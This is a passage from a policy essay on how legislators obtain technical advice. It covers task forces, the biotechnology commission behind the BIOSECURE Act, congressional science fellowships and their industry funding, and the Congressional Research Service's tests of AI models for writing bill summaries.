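American states mostly rely on temporary task forces for AI. Colorado set one up after passing a broad law on AI discrimination in 2024, and its members included legislators, company representatives and consumer advocates. In its February 2025 report, the task force sorted proposed changes to the law by how close its members were to agreement. They remained firmly divided on several of the most important ones. Legislators failed to settle these in the spring session and postponed the law in August. The task force had accurately described the dispute to them, but many of its members represented parties to it. The academics who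 advised California's governor did not represent such parties, and Senator Wiener was able to include parts of their advice in SB 53 within months.

### A commission with lawmakers on it

Four members of Congress serve on the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology: Senators Todd Young and Alex Padilla and Representatives Stephanie Bice and Ro Khanna. Unlike OTA's staff, they can introduce the commission's proposals themselves and explain them to colleagues, who may trust a fellow member more than a report.

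The commission's clearest success in the defence act for fiscal 2026 is the BIOSECURE Act, which restricts federal purchases from certain biotechnology companies with links to foreign adversaries, chiefly China, and from contractors that use those companies' equipment and services. According to Hogan Lovells' *US House Passes FY 2026 NDAA that Includes BIOSECURE*, the final text kept the government-wide ban but narrowed its scope and closed a gap that could have affected federal health programmes. The ban became law as Section 851 when President Trump signed the defence act on 18 December 2025. *New Biotech Nat'l Security Controls May Have Blunted Impact* (Gruenspecht, Beck and Cox, 2026) discusses it among other new controls.

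Members of Congress introduced the BIOSECURE Act in early 2024. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology sent a letter of support that May, almost a year before its final report. The commission helped sustain the proposal, but it deserves only part of the credit.

The commission's influence on the rest of the act is harder to measure. The Senate Armed Services Committee's July 2025 version would have required the Defense Department to write a biotechnology strategy and guidelines on ethical use, and create a Biotechnology Management Office under an official with relevant experience. Breaking Defense's *Biotech boosters win big in both HASC, SASC defense policy bills* (2025) linked the committees' versions to many of the commission's recommendations. Committee text often changes before a bill becomes law, so it is better evidence of what the committees wanted than of what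 Congress enacted. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Biotechnology in the FY 2026 NDAA* describes the provisions that survived as reflecting the commission's warnings about China.

The National Biotechnology Initiative Act, one of the main proposals of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, was still pending in 2026. It would create an office to coordinate biotechnology policy across the government. Bice offered it as an amendment to the defence bill for fiscal year 2027, with Khanna among the cosponsors. The commission's *Biotech Amendments in the FY27 NDAA Process* lists the amendment beside the recommendations it would carry out.

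A commission like this is partly an advocate. It drafts bills, looks for sponsors, publishes a newsletter and tours the country to promote biotechnology. The Office of Technology Assessment would have set out the case for and against a ban on Chinese suppliers, including what it might cost American laboratories that use them. The commission had already decided that the United States must stay ahead of China. A member of Congress who shares that aim gets expert help in pursuing it, but should look elsewhere for the best argument against it.

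The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's draft *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) would help strengthen Congress's own expertise by writing GAO's technology team into law. Individual members, as well as committees, could request the team's help, which would address one of Bimber's explanations for OTA's weakness. The team would tell every member at the start of each Congress which subjects it could analyse, watch for new technologies, and write short memoranda on the purpose and effect of pending measures. It could hire specialists in AI and biotechnology outside the usual civil service rules. The bill would authorise $13.4 million a year for ten years, after which Congress would have to renew it.

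That sum is 40 percent of OTA's last full budget, which was worth $33.4 million in 2019 prices, and inflation since 2019 makes the real share smaller. Opening the team to all 535 voting members of Congress could also bring in more requests than it can handle, though the director could organise them to keep the work moving.

The draft also shows why lawmakers still need to read clauses themselves when they have expert help. In its two-page summary, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology tells members that the bill "would appropriate" the money. The text only authorises it, so Congress would still have to vote the funds each year and could vote less or nothing. The funding clause also runs until "the date described in subsection (h)", but subsection (h) deals with organising requests and contains no date; the ten-year limit is in subsection (j). A drafter could correct this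 in a minute, and a reader needs no biology to notice it. The promise of a permanent footing also deserves some caution, since OTA has had a statute for more than fifty years but has received no funding for the last thirty.

### Fellows in lawmakers' offices

Another way to bring in knowledge is to place a scientist or engineer in a member's office. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run congressional fellowships, which usually last a year, since 1973, and TechCongress has placed people with technology backgrounds since 2016. Unlike an outside agency, a fellow sees private drafts, knows what the member wants, and is on hand when an amendment arrives in the evening.

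The funding of some congressional fellowships has drawn criticism. In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to fund AI fellows whom AAAS had placed in Senate offices. Critics objected that the companies were paying for staff who would work on rules for those companies. An earlier Politico article raised a similar concern about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, whose fellowships relied on money from Open Philanthropy. That funder had past ties to leading AI companies and a strong interest in the risk of AI catastrophe. The organisations replied that donors do not choose the fellows or decide where they work, and that fellows answer to the office that takes them.

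The reply addresses the crudest form of the objection, in which a company picks its own person, but is less effective against subtler forms. A programme that depends on a few donors has a reason to avoid selecting people who would embarrass them, and a fellow who hopes to work for an AI company next year may treat it leniently now. But an office that turns fellows away is still exposed to industry influence, because company lobbyists will still call and will be the only people in the conversation who understand the technology. Public funding would be a better remedy than turning fellows away. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's draft would allow GAO to employ fellows for up to two years, though they would work at GAO and not directly with a member.

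Fellows raise an office's technical capacity while they are there. It is unknown whether they improve its bills, because nobody seems to have compared offices that got a fellow with similar offices that applied but did not get one. Assigning fellows by lottery among the offices that apply would make this comparison possible.

### AI tools as advisers

A chatbot is available at any hour, costs little and isn't lost to staff turnover. The most relevant public test of such tools as advisers comes from the Congressional Research Service, which writes the official bill summaries on Congress.gov. Only twelve analysts write them, and thousands of bills have a late summary or none, according to First Branch Forecast's *Mix and Match*.

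In June 2026 the service's director, Karen Donfried, told a House committee that it had tested six AI models over two years on about 1,000 bills. Fewer than 3 percent of the results met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, as FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met* (2026) reports. The results surprised members, and Representative Julie Johnson concluded that policymakers should not have a false sense of security about AI.

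How well the result applies to today's tools depends on which models the service used, and neither FedScoop nor the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service* names them. The committee's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy & Implementation* (2023) records that the Library of Congress, which houses the service, was already experimenting with bill summaries by October 2023. In March 2024 the service's interim director said it was developing five models for the task, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Models to Help Summarize Bills Being Developed in Congress* (2024). At least some of the six may therefore be models from 2024 or earlier, which are far weaker than those of late 2026. For fiscal 2027 the service plans to compare ChatGPT, Claude, Google AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot. The comparison will be more informative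 if the service also publishes the version of each.

The single percentage hides other things a member would want to know. Legis1, a website that covers Congress, puts the number of summaries at 3,000. If each model wrote 500 and one of them met the standards 15 percent of the time while the other five managed 0.5 percent, the combined rate would be

(15 + 5 × 0.5) / 6 = 2.9 percent.

The service could then reasonably drop five models and keep working with the sixth. The published figure also doesn't separate summaries that invented a provision, which are dangerous, from those that needed a single word changed, which would save an analyst time. There is no matching figure for analysts' own unedited first drafts.

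The test is still good evidence against publishing the output of those six models unchecked. The service has sensibly responded by looking for smaller tasks, such as identifying bills about to reach the floor so that analysts can summarise those first. It has asked for $1.6 million a year for a more specialised, confidential model and five staff to work on it.

Better models will probably pass the next test far more often, and summaries are the easier part of the service's work. Advice on an AI bill also raises a conflict of interest that accuracy alone won't solve, because most of the tools on the service's list come from companies that the bill would regulate and that lobby on it. This matters even if no company slants its chatbot deliberately. An office that asks a company's chatbot whether the FRONTIER Act is too strict is taking advice from an interested party's product, and it cannot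 inspect how the company trained it. Asking several companies' chatbots helps only a little, because they were trained on much of the same text. A model that Congress controlled would reduce the conflict of interest, and the Library of Congress has asked for $5.4 million for a platform to develop its own, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026).

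Advice bodies can also promise lawmakers confidentiality. Donfried told members that nobody would learn what they had asked the service. An office that pastes a secret draft into an ordinary chatbot account has no such promise from a body that works only for Congress.

### How much members must know to use advice

Advice bodies can stand in for much of lawmakers' own technical knowledge. OTA's readers did not need to know how a polygraph measures sweat and breathing, and the MPs who voted on mitochondrial donation could rely on expert panels for the biology. A member with a capable research service, experienced committee staff and a few weeks can get by with very little technical knowledge if they ask early and take the time to read the answer.

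A legislator who can consult an advice body still has to recognise when to ask it a question. An amendment that drops equipment makers from a gene synthesis bill can look like a minor drafting change. No adviser will comment on it unless somebody sends it to them, and in the last hours before a vote there may be time for only one telephone call. The members who lead on a bill, and their aides, therefore need enough conceptual understanding to spot the clause that matters, though most of their colleagues can follow their judgment.

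Members also need basic numeracy, or they may misread a correctly reported false-positive rate. When advisers disagree, as they did over missile defence, a member has to ask what each side assumes. Knowing a little physics would have helped members assess Carter's paper, and so would asking whether his critics were defending a near-perfect shield or a more modest one.

The less support a legislature has, the more its members need to know. A member of Congress can ask the Government Accountability Office about an AI bill, while a state senator in South Dakota has a small research office, two days and perhaps a chatbot. The senator therefore has to be better at judging the answers.
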